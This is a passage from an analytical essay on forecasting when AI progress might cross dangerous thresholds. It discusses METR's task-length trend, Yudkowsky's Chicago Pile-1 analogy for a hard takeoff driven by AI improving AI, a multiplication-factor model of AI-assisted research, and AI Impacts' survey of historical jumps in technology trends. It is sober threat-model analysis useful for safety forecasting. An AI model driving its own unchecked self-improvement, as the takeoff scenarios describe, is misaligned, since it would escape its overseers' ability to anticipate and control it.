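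If the analogy holds, the AI trend might level off as clock speeds did. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* describes a preprint by University of Pennsylvania researchers, who argued that METR's apparent exponential was an S-curve close to its plateau. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the same day, and these stayed on the exponential. The foundation considers the preprint effectively debunked. The new models are good evidence against an immediate plateau but provide little evidence about a later one, because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential wherever its ceiling is.

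Chips also show that one measure can stall while another keeps rising. When clock speeds stopped rising, transistor counts kept growing, but software that could not use several cores gained little from the extra transistors. Naam's finding that real tasks inside OpenAI are lengthening much more slowly than benchmark tasks may be a similar divergence between two measures.

### The Chicago reactor

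Eliezer Yudkowsky has used Chicago Pile-1 to argue that AI progress could speed up suddenly. He told the story in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a November 2008 blog post written during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky replied that a process can keep repeating the same step and still change abruptly. The pile's reaction dies out when k, the neutron multiplication factor, is 0.9994 and keeps growing when k is 1.0006, a difference of only one brick or a foot of control rod. AI that improves AI might pass a similar point.

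He called the analogy "inexact", mainly because every fission is much like the last, while a programmer can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. He therefore didn't expect self-improvement to proceed at a smooth, calculable rate. In *Hard Takeoff*, written a week or so later, he doubted that any mathematics could "predict quantitatively the trajectory of a hard takeoff", meaning a very rapid rise to superhuman ability. He was using the most accurately forecast threshold of the 1940s to argue that the AI threshold might not be predictable.

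One reader objected that Fermi had made a precise prediction from a powerful model, and that Hanson resembled Fermi more than Yudkowsky did because Hanson also reasoned from a model. Another replied that Hanson had only drawn a rough line through a few historical events, but granted that Yudkowsky had not produced a quantitative model either.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made this lack of a model their main point in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The pile stood in a big city without a containment building, and high school dropouts stacked many of its bricks. They argue that it was safe because Fermi understood the process in advance, and that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well. If experts can't agree where a threshold lies, they see that as a reason to stop moving toward it. They concede that good physics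 can fail too, as in the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo, where the explosion was three times as powerful as expected because the designers had thought one form of lithium was inert.

This version of the argument makes a good case for caution but is less convincing as a description of how a threshold arrives. The pile's readings had climbed steeply over the last few layers, so even an experimenter without Fermi's theory would have seen that something was changing fast. The original post suggests instead that such a person would have expected layer 57 to behave much like layer 56.

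If AI research feeds on itself in a similar way, its approach to the threshold should be detectable too. Suppose human researchers supply a steady stream of improvements, and each improvement lets AI make k more. Total progress is then the human stream times 1/(1 − k), the same factor as for source neutrons in a pile. A doubled pace corresponds to a k of 0.5. METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic gives 0.47, and its range of 1.3 to 3 gives 0.23 to 0.67. Crediting AI with only 80% of the acceleration, as METR does, lowers the central figure to 0.42. In this simple model, Anthropic was still well short of growth that would continue without human input.

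These numbers cannot be used to predict a date. Fermi's team could hold k steady until a reading settled. In AI research, k may rise whenever the models improve, and an improvement can take months to affect the pace of progress, so the reading would lag behind the true value. The successive estimates for Anthropic also covered different sets of models, so a line through their inverses would mean very little. A developer can pause its own training, but that does not lower k for its competitors.

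Yudkowsky has suggested a second kind of threshold that would leave no such trace. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes him on the difference between humans and chimpanzees, which share about 95% of their DNA. He takes this difference as a light hint that general intelligence becomes far more powerful once its last component is in place. One evolutionary example is weak evidence, but a trend in task length could not rule out the idea.

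### How often trends jump

Even with a good scale, a forecaster will misdate the threshold if the trend jumps past it. AI Impacts looked for such jumps in 38 trends from 21 areas of technology, including ship sizes, explosives and chess programs. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate, minus the years that had actually passed.

Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, gives the example of suspension bridges. The longest span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, an average of 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge in New York added more than 500 metres to the record, putting it about 130 years ahead of the trend.

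| | 10 years or more | 100 years or more | Robust | Robust and 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 | 16 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

"Robust" means a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new record to stand out from it. One event can cause jumps in several trends, so the 88 jumps came from 63 events, and the 14 in the last column came from ten.

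Nearly a third of the trends contained a large, robust jump, but this share should not be read as an estimate for technology in general. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* says the researchers started from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped and deliberately picked promising ones. Even in this sample, 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps, according to Grace's summary.

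Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged that 19 had jumped, 12 of them by a large amount, and guessed that about four of the 12, or 8% of the full list, would hold up as large and robust under a thorough check. His method was much quicker, mostly reading each technology's Wikipedia article, and he warned that his interest in jumps might lead him to see too many. A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the group had studied eight of the same technologies. Sempere had marked seven of them as plausibly big jumps, and AI Impacts had confirmed three. This supports his discount from 12 to about four, though eight cases are too few to support it very strongly.

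For AI he raised the chance of a large, robust jump to about 30%, though he admitted that he had no principled way of doing so. AI Impacts, however, put the default chance of a particular large jump quite low in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can. AI Impacts found the arguments for treating it as an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

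These percentages don't transfer easily to METR's trend, because a jump measured in years means something different when growth is fast. At a doubling time of four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, a factor of about a billion. The successor to a model with a 16-hour horizon would have to do tasks of nearly two million years to count as even a moderate jump. Yet for someone dating an AI threshold, a jump of one year is already serious. One of Sempere's readers made a similar calculation for money. A secret AI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project might have cost $1 trillion in 2020, when leading projects cost about $100 million. At the rate at which training computation was then growing, spending ten thousand times as much would have put the programme less than four years ahead.

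The survey also counts only progress that came earlier than the trend predicted. If a record doesn't improve for a century and then returns to its old trend all at once, AI Impacts finds no jump, although forecasts from that trend would have been badly wrong for the years between. The forecasts of factoring records that came late and of supersonic fleets that never appeared were wrong in this way, so the survey understates how often forecast dates are wrong.

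The survey's findings on where jumps occur are more useful. Trends that had looked consistently exponential or linear were about half as likely to contain a jump as trends whose shape kept changing, which is mildly encouraging for METR's series. Neither of the survey's two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump equal to ten years of progress. Secondary features of a product, such as the size of a ship, jumped much more often than measures of overall performance, and a single dangerous skill may be more like a secondary feature.

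Sharp changes in growth rate were also common. Grace counted 15 trends that had them, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. In 1956, for example, the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, put the airspeed record 19 years ahead of its trend, and the average annual gain then rose from 16 to 129 mph. A forecaster who treats an unexpectedly strong AI model as a lucky outlier and keeps the old doubling time may be wrong about both the jump and the growth rate after it.

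Some jumps were predictable from a trend that people were not plotting. Aeroplanes were faster than ocean liners well before 1919, but the record speed for crossing the Atlantic did not change until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The record then rose fourfold. The same happened with missiles in August 1957, when the Soviet R-7, the rocket that launched Sputnik two months later, flew its full range. The fastest way to deliver a weapon across the Atlantic had been an aircraft at 288 knots. The R-7 flew at about 10,000 knots, a jump equal to roughly 500 years of progress at the earlier rate. An unpowered missile has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cover the distance, so Grace argues that anyone following the speed of rockets could have seen the jump coming. The 20-step attack on a network is similar, with reliability per step as the trend to follow.
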